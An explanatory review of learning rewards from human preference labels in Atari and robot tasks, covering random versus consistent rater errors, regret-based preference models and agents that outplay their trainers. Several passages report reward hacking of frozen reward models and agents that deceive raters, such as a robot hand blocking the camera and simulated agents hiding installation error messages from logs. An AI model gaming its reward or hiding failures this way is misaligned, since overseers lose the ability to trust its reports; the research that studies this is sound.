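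Mistakes in comparing nearly identical clips can be almost harmless. In Walker, with 40% errors, the agent scored 360 when the rater confused similar clips and 120 when the mistakes were spread evenly over all pairs. Li and colleagues also tested real mistakes, using AI models that can interpret images as raters in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time. If those errors had been spread evenly, the agent would have needed about 140 times as many labels, according to the formula. But it learned the task fairly well, with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), while an agent trained with evenly spread mistakes at the same rate got −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, even the largest model was wrong 29.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% in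 CartPole, and none of the models trained a successful agent.

An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a rater. A rater who is wrong 10% of the time about clear hits and misses may do more harm than one who is wrong 40% of the time about clips that hardly differ.

### The right order but the wrong amounts

An agent adds up rewards over thousands of steps, so it needs to learn how much better one event is than another. Random mistakes can distort those differences even when they don't change the order of any pair, and more labels won't correct the distortion.

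Suppose clips contain either a large event with a true reward of 8, a small event with a reward of 1, or nothing. Raters compare each pair of clip types equally often, and 10% of the labels come out reversed. Without the reversals, the large event would beat an empty clip in 99.97% of comparisons, but in the recorded labels it wins only 90%. Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula to these labels gives a much smaller difference in reward. With unlimited labels, the reward model would settle at about 2.6 for the large event and 0.65 for the small one. The order is still correct. But if the agent can have either one large event or five small ones, it should choose the large one, which is worth 8 rather than 5, and the reward model instead scores the five small ones higher, at about 3.2 to 2.6.

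The correction in the Atari studies is meant to prevent this compression. If a researcher knows the error rate and builds it into the predicted probability, the reward model recovers the true amounts, given enough labels. If the assumed rate is too low, some of the compression remains. *B-Pref* tried a remedy that looks similar, changing the labels themselves from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, and found that it barely helped. This change stops the reward model from becoming overconfident but compresses the amounts even further.

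### Why small errors grow

A reward model can pass a test of accuracy and still train a bad agent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels for a language model's reward model with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model picked the better answer about 80% of the time on one standard test. With half of them random, its accuracy was 76%, and it fell to near chance, at 53%, only when all of them were random. This decline was gentle compared with the collapse in Button Press. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but we can generally expect agents to suffer more because they choose their own examples and look for the ones that the reward model scores highest, while somebody else chooses the examples in a test.

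Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 ways of playing. Their true values and the reward model's errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The option the reward model scores highest will seem to be about 4.6 above average but will really be about 2.3 above, because half of its apparent advantage is error. The truly best option is about 3.2 above average, so the errors make the agent's choice worse, but it is still much better than a random one. However, if the reward model overrates a single option by 10, the agent will almost certainly choose it, whatever its true value.

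Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under well-behaved conditions of the first kind, random mistakes only slow learning. Their measure of optimisation, K, is how far a system's behaviour may depart from where it started. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula change the constant in front but not the shape of the curve. The researchers tested this on language models, using a large reward model as the rater. With 33.6% of 300,000 labels wrong, the gain followed much the same curve, although they suspect the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear. Because the curve is logarithmic, mistakes reduce the gain only slightly when labels are plentiful. If a 40% error rate made 300,000 labels only as useful as 12,000, the gain would be about 14%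 smaller under the curve's formula.

Their result also implies that an agent with few labels shouldn't optimise very hard, since raising K beyond log M brings no gain and may do harm. In the experiment, the researchers could report the result at its peak because they could see the true reward, but someone with only human labels can't tell where the peak is. The proof also assumes that the reward model is the best that could be inferred from its labels. The Atari agents didn't have such a reward model, and nothing limited how far they could move from their early play.

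In games, small errors in the reward model also accumulate over time. Cheng and colleagues show that if the reward model is wrong by δ per step on average, the agent's estimate of its total future reward can be wrong by as much as δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after each step of delay. In the Atari runs γ was 0.99, so the error in the total could be up to 100 times the average error per step.

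If a broken brick is worth 1 and the reward model overrates sitting in a corner by 0.02 per step, sitting there indefinitely looks as good as breaking two bricks right away. In a clip of 25 steps, the error adds up to only 0.5, so the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the corner to an equally worthless clip 62% of the time, when they would really split evenly. Detecting this error takes about 70 comparisons involving that situation, or over 100 if 10% of the labels are wrong. In a run with 6,800 labels for the whole game, few situations get that many comparisons until the agent starts to spend much of its time in them.

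Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens if no new labels arrive at that point by freezing the reward model from their most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model was already fully trained. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The reward model's output climbed steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored as excellent. These reward models had learned from oracle labels, which contained no rater mistakes, so the errors came from limited data. Careless labels would presumably add more.

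Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they collected all their labels at the start of training. In that experiment, the Pong agent that kept up the same rally endlessly had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. The labels were accurate, but they covered a kind of play that the agent soon stopped producing.

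Fresh labels are the remedy in both cases. Once an agent starts to exploit an error, the exploit appears in the clips, and raters can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labels kept coming in, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the reward model's output rose, especially when many of the labels were wrong.

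## What do consistent errors do that more labels cannot repair?

With more labels, a reward model predicts its raters' preferences more accurately. If the raters consistently prefer something other than what the researchers intended, a larger dataset only makes the model reproduce that error more closely.

### A rater who values returns too highly

Suppose a rater in Breakout values each return of the ball at 1 and each broken brick at 0.05. Clip A shows one return and one broken brick, which add up to 1.05. In clip B the ball is behind the wall, where it breaks ten bricks while the paddle has nothing to do, so the rater's total is only 0.5. If every brick earns the same number of points, clip B scores ten times as much as clip A. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers A with probability

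exp(1.05) / (exp(1.05) + exp(0.5)) = 0.63.

The share of votes for A will probably lie within ten points of 63% after 100 comparisons of clips like these, and within one point after 10,000. Collecting more labels won't shift the votes towards B. The reward model fits these votes best when its totals for A and B differ by 0.55, as the rater's do, and comparisons with other clips determine how much of that difference comes from returns and how much from bricks. An agent trained on this reward model would earn 5.4 for clearing the whole wall of 108 bricks, less than it would for six returns.

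Majority voting makes the error worse. A majority of five such raters prefers A 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 prefers it over 99% of the time, because voting removes the chance variation that produced the votes for B. The 10% allowance for random answers doesn't help either. It treats some votes for B as slips, so if the rater never slips, the reward model's estimate of the gap between the clips grows from 0.55 to 0.61.

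Hiring different raters helps only if they have different biases. Neural networks tolerate many random labelling errors, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that standard training doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, and that raters who work under the same conditions may well share a bias. It cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning, where a larger dataset did not reliably stop a bias from growing.

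A biased reward model can also look accurate for a long time. In ordinary Breakout play, most returns lead to a broken brick, so a model that mainly counts returns ranks many clips much as the score would. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a mixture,

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is true quality, *s* is some other feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the weight on true quality. As long as *q* and *s* rise together, *r* predicts quality well. But a system that maximises *r* may find outputs with a high *s* and a low *q*, and its true quality can then end up lower than before training. In Breakout, *q* and *s* come apart at the tunnel, where bricks break without any returns.

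All this assumes that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If they don't, even unlimited labels lead only to the reward that best fits the choices, which may not match what the raters favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four possible answers to a prompt. Raters prefer answer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* 94% of the time and *c* to *b* 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Two of the answers share a trait that the raters' choices favour on average, measured in log-odds, yet the best-fitting reward gives those two a lower average score than the other two.

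### How raters come to reward the wrong thing

In Breakout, raters valued returning the ball so highly that the agent sometimes gained by dropping it. Similarly, contractors marked deaths in Montezuma's Revenge as bad although the game deducts no points for them, and Ibarz and colleagues report that this made the agent passive.

Suppose the reward model gives 1 for fetching a key and −0.5 for a death, and an agent that still plays badly gets the key in one attempt out of ten and dies in the other nine. Its average reward per attempt is then 0.1 − 0.45, or −0.35. Standing still gives 0, so the agent stands still and never gets the practice that would make an attempt worthwhile. The same attempts have a positive average under the game's own scoring, so there the agent has a reason to keep trying. These numbers are invented, but any penalty large enough to outweigh the rare successes has this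 effect. The raters may have been following instructions, since those from the 2017 study called a clip that shows a death "definitely bad". Careless mistakes also did unusual harm in this game, so the penalty for dying explains only part of the poor result.

Raters also tried to help the agent explore. Ibarz and colleagues had thought people might do better than the oracle in games with rare rewards, since a person can encourage a promising move long before it earns points. The labels show that the contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. But this preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

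A likely reason is that the agent could collect reward for the same progress repeatedly. If the reward model gives 1 for every step towards a door and 0 for every step back, an agent that paces back and forth in front of the door gets 1 every two steps indefinitely. Rewarding progress is safe if retreating subtracts as much as advancing added, because every round trip then adds up to zero. A rater could achieve this by marking retreats down, but in a clip of under two seconds, a retreat from one door can easily look like exploration in another direction.

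Some consistent errors come from the set-up and would occur with any rater. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player has to surface for air, but the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to do so, even with oracle labels. Only a small penalty stood in for the end of a game, and an agent that stayed down could gain more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost through that penalty. An agent trained with oracle labels, demonstrations and automatic labels scored 500, while one trained on the game score and demonstrations reached 12,400.

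Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Q\*bert with 5,500 human comparisons, and it never got past the first level. With the same number of oracle labels, it reached 13,000 points. They suspected that short clips of this game were confusing and hard to judge. If confused raters guess, more labels can help because the guesses average out. But if the same situations lead every rater to answer "can't tell", those pairs never enter the data, and if every rater overlooks the same detail, the learned reward won't reflect it.

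Longer clips give a rater more context but take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time just to understand a short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison but less useful per frame. However, the evidence against short clips is fairly weak. Raters in the later study judged clips of the same length, and the study's reward model for Q\*bert still matched the score well over longer stretches of play.

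### Raters who judge the decision

Both Atari studies used the Bradley–Terry formula in a form that assumes raters add up the rewards within a clip and ignore everything else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), and give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads straight for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second.

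Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the play in a clip falls short of the best possible play from the same starting point. In a game without chance,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that perfect play could still collect from a given situation. Suppose that perfect play could earn 30 more points in Breakout with the ball now in play. In one clip, the agent breaks a 1-point brick and then misses an easy return, so its regret is 30 − (1 + 0), or 29. In another, it makes a difficult return and breaks nothing, so its regret is 30 − (0 + 30), or 0. The sum of rewards favours the first clip and regret favours the second.

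Raters who like returns may therefore understand the game better than the oracle does. But regret alone can't explain what happened in Breakout. A rater who judged clips only by regret would mark down a miss but give no bonus for a return, since a return only avoids a loss. Clips of good tunnel play would also have zero regret, and under such ratings an agent would gain nothing from dropping a ball to get an easy hit.

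To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret formula gave people's answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for guessing. This advantage is small, and with about 180 or more comparisons both formulas produced nearly perfect routes. However, some of those comparisons came from a second round, which the researchers added only to help the sum-of-rewards formula. Without that round, the sum-of-rewards formula produced routes worse than random driving.

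They also prove that if raters judge by the sum of rewards, even unlimited labels may not reveal the best strategy. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would average −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But a rater who never makes a mistake ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the labels would be identical. A rater who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more, because mistakes become rarer as the gap between two outcomes grows. A rater who judges regret avoids the problem by preferring the better decision, whatever its outcome.

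If people judge by regret, researchers who assume they judge by summed reward misread every label in the same way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does surprisingly little harm. A perfectly fitted reward model gives 0 to the best action in every situation and a negative number to every other action. The best strategy stays the same, and the agent even learns it faster, because a bad move brings an immediate penalty.

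Imperfect fits are riskier. If the numbers around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent gets the highest total by going round it forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent gets the highest total by ending the task, even when it ought to carry on. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, an agent that treated these numbers as rewards performed differently from one that took the action with the highest number. In 73 of those runs, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which agent would do better. More labels do help with this problem. When the researchers also included what happens after a task ends, the numbers for the best actions moved closer to 0 as the dataset grew.

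### Raters who see only part of the situation

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it with its hand, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The raters wanted a real grasp and may have watched carefully, but they all saw the scene from the same angle, so more raters would have made the same mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth.

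Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the general case where raters see only part of the situation. In their model, the rater looks at a clip, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the clip by the average reward under that belief. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, then with unlimited comparisons the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

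In the robot hand example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1, and raters think there is an 80% chance of a grasp when the hand covers the object. A real attempt succeeds half the time, and a success looks just like a hand held in front of the object, so an attempt earns 0.4 on average. Holding the hand in front of the object always earns 0.8, although its true value is 0. More labels would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise without correcting it.

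According to Lang and colleagues, an agent that looks best to raters but isn't must do at least one of two things. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best agent. The robot hand did this, though the term doesn't require intent to deceive. The second is overjustification, in which the agent makes raters underestimate it less, at the expense of the task. Their example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

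The researchers simulated two tasks in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. In the first, the agent can hide error messages, and a rater who isn't suspicious enough when the log doesn't mention the installation will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can switch on a long report that the rater would rather not read. A rater who is too suspicious of silence will still prefer the long report. The researchers tried two levels of suspicion in each task and trained the reward model on the rater's exact choice probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. Standard training led to the wrong behaviour in all four cases.

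A learner that knew exactly what the rater saw and believed found the best behaviour in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, the agent kept hiding errors because some outcomes look identical to the rater. Suppose a log reports success, and the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent suppressed error messages or left them on. If the rater's choices show that this log is worth 5 on average, the two possibilities may be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. All three pairs of values fit every label the rater could ever give, and the second rewards the agent for suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It was also present in one of the three successful cases, where they attribute the good result to luck.

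In some tasks there is no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned reward. But researchers still have to know what raters believe, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a situation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a short list of features the rater thinks are present, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". If researchers know that a rater believed this, they can count the rater's approval as approval of grasping, even though no grasp took place. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across the clips to separate the features. This work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might one day supply the list of features.

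### Which errors shrink

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put random and consistent errors into one formula. An agent plays K games, and after each game M raters compare its play with that of a fixed reference player. Each rater's chance of preferring the agent may differ from an ideal rater's chance, and ω is the most that these differences can add up to over all K games. With the algorithm they propose, the agent's total shortfall against the best possible agent grows roughly as

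√(K/M) + ω.

The first term comes from chance, and adding raters reduces it. The second comes from consistent differences and doesn't depend on the number of raters. For example, if every rater is off by 0.05 in each of 10,000 games, ω is 500. The two terms are then 100 and 500 with one rater, and 10 and 500 with a hundred. Playing more games doesn't reduce the second term per game either. With one rater, going from 10,000 games to a million lowers the first term from 0.01 to 0.001 per game, while the second stays at 0.05. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures show only how the terms grow.

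Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Unless the average difference between the raters and the ideal shrinks over time, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent's average shortfall will shrink. Many biases do less damage than this worst case. A rater who slightly undervalues bricks may still train an agent that plays perfectly, as long as the error doesn't change which strategy is best.

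The effect of biased labels also depends on the algorithm. The one Shi and colleagues propose gives less weight to comparisons in situations where its estimates are still uncertain, which stops a small bias from spreading. A standard algorithm that treats biased labels as unbiased can have a shortfall that grows as ω√K, where K is the number of games. With one rater, 10,000 games and an ω of only 10, that comes to 1,000, compared with about 110 for the proposed algorithm.

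### When raters improve on the score

Departing from the score sometimes helped. Raters preferred clips in which Ant, the four-legged robot, stood upright, and their judgments worked better than the robot's official reward, which already included a bonus for staying upright. However, Christiano and colleagues chose what to reward, and the contractors judged the clips by their instructions. Those instructions put standing upright first, then the height of the robot's body, and used speed only to break ties between equally upright robots.

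The instructions for Enduro mentioned only passing cars and avoiding being passed, so the contractors apparently decided for themselves to reward progress towards passing a car. Their labels let the agent beat one trained on the score, but mainly by making up for a learning algorithm that rarely passed a car by accident. This help mattered less with a stronger learning algorithm. With oracle labels alone, the older agent scored 0 in Enduro, while the agent of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600. Human labels beat oracle labels in only one of their nine games, Beamrider.

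In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes just before success, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

The same kind of guidance did harm in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge because it competed with the goal. A robot can stand upright while it runs, and a driver who keeps catching up with other cars will eventually pass them. But a Breakout player can't return the ball while it is behind the wall, and the surest way to avoid dying in Montezuma's Revenge is to do nothing. Rewarding an extra behaviour is therefore safe if the best strategy for the original goal remains the best with the added reward, and most useful when the agent would otherwise seldom succeed.

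### When a difference is an error

When raters' judgments differ from the game's score, the difference is an error only if the score measures what people want. Christiano and colleagues also used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. It did so almost exactly for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted its driving. The agent drove poorly by the game's scoring but did what its raters had asked.

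A better test is whether the raters would still approve if they could see everything the agent did. The contractors who marked deaths as bad presumably wanted a careful explorer, but they got an agent that hardly explored. Those who rewarded hitting the ball back in Breakout got an agent that sometimes let it drop on purpose. Both agents fail by the raters' own standards, so we don't need the score to judge them. The robot hand also fails, because anyone watching from the side would have withdrawn their approval.

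The test is hard to apply to things that nobody can see. The official rewards for the simulated robots deduct points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this deduction because raters can't see torques on video and so couldn't have taught the agents to limit them. Their human-trained agents then came close to the official reward in most tasks, but that reward no longer included the deduction.

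## How can an agent outplay the people who trained it?

An agent trained on people's judgments can outplay them because people can be much better at judging play than at playing. A reward model can also learn from mediocre games what makes one game better than another, and so favour play that is better than any of them. When an agent learns from many people, their independent mistakes may cancel out.

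### What copying leaves out

The most direct way to learn from a person is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as training a neural network to predict what the player did in each recorded situation, on the assumption that the player acted optimally. The network therefore doesn't learn to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Suppose a person knows that a strike is the best throw in bowling but gets one only once in ten throws. An agent trained to copy the person's throws will also get about one strike in ten. If the person instead watches an agent bowl and approves of its strikes, the agent can try different throws, find one that wins approval, and repeat it.

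An agent trained only to copy demonstrations doesn't learn a reward, so it has nothing to aim for beyond the play it copies. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, could in principle do better. But Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that these methods typically look for a reward under which the demonstrations seem nearly perfect. A reward of zero for everything meets that requirement because it makes all play equally good.

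An agent trained to copy a player may do slightly better than that player, but Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) expect this only if the player's mistakes are close to uniformly random (*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*). In their Breakout experiment, the demonstrations averaged 34.5 points and the agent copying them averaged 29.8. Methods designed for noisy demonstrations don't fully solve this problem, because they tend to treat the data as a mixture of optimal and poor play in which optimal play dominates (*Imitating the Imperfect*, 2026).

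### Judging a throw and making one

The clearest case of people training an agent to beat them comes from Atari Bowling. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), the trainer watches the agent play and signals live how good or bad its behaviour is, instead of comparing clips. A neural network learns to predict this signal for every action the agent could take, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't add up future rewards, so the trainer has to signal directly which action is right.

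In this game, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can then make it spin once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270. Agents trained for days on the game score reached only 35 to 70, probably because points come rarely.

A person needs time to react, so the program applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. This suited the trainers, who judged results more than technique and tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

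Fifteen minutes of feedback gave the program only about 1,000 signals, and it used two techniques to learn from so few. Before anyone gave feedback, part of the network had learned from images of random play to compress the screen into 100 numbers. The program also stored the signals and trained on them repeatedly.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' average score after seven minutes. By the end they had also passed the score of the professional tester who is the usual, rather weak, human standard for Atari. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainer, and the other three at least matched theirs.

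Two games are a small sample of anyone's ability, and the agents' scores fluctuated during training, so the count of six is uncertain. But this experiment compares agents with the people who trained them, which neither of the Atari preference studies did. It also helps separate the effect of the judge from that of the learner, because another nine people trained agents with an older version of the method that used a simple linear formula instead of a deep network, and those agents learned nothing useful in the same time.

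Warnell and colleagues describe Bowling as difficult to perform but not difficult to critique. Anyone can see how many pins have fallen, while hitting them takes a precise position and a well-timed spin. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) conclude from this experiment that the trainers' expertise doesn't limit the agent's performance. That is true of their expertise as players, but their skill as judges still mattered. Bowling requires very little skill to judge because every throw has a visible result within seconds.

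### Enduro and Pong

Ibarz and colleagues reported superhuman play in two of their nine games, Enduro and Pong. In both, they compared the agent with the professional tester who recorded the demonstrations.

In Enduro, the tester averaged 641 points, with a best game of 803. The trained agents beat that average in every condition, including the one where contractors supplied the labels. Their reward model also followed the game score closely, especially over long stretches of play. Nobody measured how well the contractors drove, but with five minutes of practice they probably didn't drive better than a professional tester.

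The tester drove fairly poorly, which made the standard easy to beat but also made the demonstrations harmful. With oracle labels, agents scored 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Extra labels didn't raise the score of agents that had demonstrations, because part of the training kept pushing them to imitate the tester. Their score rose when the researchers gradually removed that part. The same change lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester played very well and the agent needed someone to copy.

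In Pong, the agent trained on oracle labels won by an average of 19 points out of a possible 21, while the professional tester lost by 8 on average and never finished ahead. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on oracle labels. In Breakout, agents trained on oracle labels also passed the tester's best game. These results show that a few thousand comparisons contain enough information to train an agent past a professional tester if the comparisons are accurate, but they don't show that people can train a superhuman player.

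### Learning from a ranking of bad games

Raters in all of these experiments kept judging the agent as it improved, so they eventually saw play that was better than their own. Brown and colleagues tested whether an agent could play better than its training examples without this continued feedback. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), starts with 12 complete games ranked from worst to best. In the main experiments, an artificial agent played these games at various points in its training, and the game score determined the ranking.

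For most games, the program then cuts 6,000 pairs of clips out of the recordings, each 50 to 100 observations long. It always labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as better, so some labels are wrong, because a good game can have dull stretches. To avoid the worst mistakes, it never compares an early part of the better game with a later part of the worse one. A reward model learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. A new agent then trains on the reward model's output for 50 million frames, a quarter of what the agents in the preference studies had, and nobody adds labels during the process.

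Suppose three games of Breakout end with 5, 15 and 30 broken bricks, and a rater ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward model that gives every broken brick the same positive value reproduces the ranking. It also scores a game with 108 broken bricks above all three, although no game in the ranking came close to that number. A model that rewards only the best player's actions does not favor breaking more bricks than that player did.

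The reward models seemed to learn something of this kind. In Breakout, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed many bricks gone and the ball heading for another, and the screen with the lowest showed an intact wall. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien dead, a point no demonstration had reached.

The table shows the results and those of a second experiment in which people ranked the same games. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 games from the best of three training runs, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

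| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranking by game score | Accuracy of crowd workers' ranking | T-REX, ranking by crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
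| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

When the demonstrations were ranked by score, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight games. A method that copied the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game, scoring 13 in Breakout. But the demonstrations came from another agent, not a person, and beating a poor demonstration doesn't make an agent superhuman. T-REX's score of 221 in Breakout is about seven times the professional tester's level, but its 587 in Enduro, though seven times the best demonstration, is below the 641 that the tester averaged in the 2018 study.

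In a test with human players, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of novices by game score. The novices' best Q\*bert score was 875, while the agent averaged 6,869. The agent also beat them in Space Invaders, by 1,092 to 470, and in Video Pinball, by 20,000 to 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which involve mazes and several competing goals, it scored far below them.

### When crowd workers ranked the games

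The second experiment replaced the game score with human judgments. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short description of each game's goal, watched two recordings side by side and said which player did better. Six votes decided each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs that ended in a tie or in "Not Sure". For the remaining 54 to 59 pairs per game, the workers' choices matched the score 63% to 88% of the time in seven games and 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

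The Breakout ranking was the most accurate, with 52 of 59 pairs in the right order, and the agent trained on it scored 253. This is the highest Breakout score from human judgments in any of these experiments. The agent trained on recorded play had reached 33.5 with crowd labels. The flawless ranking led to a score of 221, but the difference is probably luck, since each score is the best of only three runs.

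The crowd workers were also less likely than the 2018 contractors to overvalue returning the ball, since the damage to the wall is easy to see over a whole game. The researchers hid the score from the reward model but don't mention hiding it from the workers, who might have read it off the screen. In most games, though, the workers can't have relied on the score, or their rankings would have been more accurate.

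The workers' accuracy alone didn't predict whether an agent would succeed. They made errors at similar rates in Beam Rider (20 of 54 pairs) and Enduro (24 of 58), yet the Beam Rider agent more than doubled the best demonstration's score and the Enduro agent scored nothing. The Enduro workers may have misranked pairs that mattered more, or learning Enduro may require more accurate rankings. Even with a perfect ranking, the Enduro agent learned nothing from short clips, and the researchers had to train its reward model on whole games, keeping one frame in every three to six.

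Brown and colleagues measured the effect of ranking mistakes with a simulated one-legged robot. They randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in a correct ranking, and the agent's performance did not suffer much until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. These errors are fairly mild, because a few swaps between neighbours mostly confuse recordings of similar quality. A rater who placed the best recording last could do more harm at the same error rate.

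### Where the extension fails

Several reward functions may fit the same ranking of bad games, and they can disagree about good games. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won, probably because a game ends when one player reaches 21 points. A player who loses 21–15 lasts much longer than one who loses 21–0, so among losing games, a longer game is a sign of skill. Among winning games the relation reverses, because a strong player who wins 21–0 also finishes quickly. The demonstrations contained only losing games, so the model could not learn about the reversal from them. The agent still scored −2, better than the best demonstration's −6, but with the crowd's ranking its score fell to −13.

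T-REX scored zero in Hero, a game in which the player blows up walls, fights enemies and rescues people in a maze. Brown and colleagues blame the game's complexity and a reward model that generalized poorly beyond the demonstrations. In the 2018 study, agents had learned to exploit a frozen reward model in games including Hero. T-REX's reward model is always frozen, so nobody can correct it when the agent finds a loophole.

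A high score doesn't prove that the reward model was right. In Q\*bert, the reward model's predictions matched the game score poorly, but the agent learned to earn points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

D-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, produces a ranking without a judge. It trains a clone to imitate the player, then makes the clone choose random actions at five rates, from 2% to 100%. It ranks more random play lower, and T-REX then learns a reward function from the ranking and trains an agent on it. In Breakout, D-REX scored 95 from demonstrations whose best was 59. It beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games and again failed in Pong, where it scored −9.5 from demonstrations that averaged 3.7. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, so these results involve no human players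 or raters.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition under which the agent is certain to beat the average demonstration. It assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The demonstrator's shortfall, compared with the best possible play, must be greater than

*d* + 2*δ* / (1 − γ),

where *δ* is the reward model's largest error in any situation, γ is the discount factor and *d* measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from the best behaviour in those features. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the required shortfall. A poor demonstrator therefore leaves more room for mistakes in the reward, while a nearly perfect one leaves almost none. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may beat its demonstrator without meeting it.

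### Many players, scattered mistakes

An agent trained to imitate people can also outplay them if there are enough of them and they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks only to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The networks were given no board or list of rules, and nobody judged their moves. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

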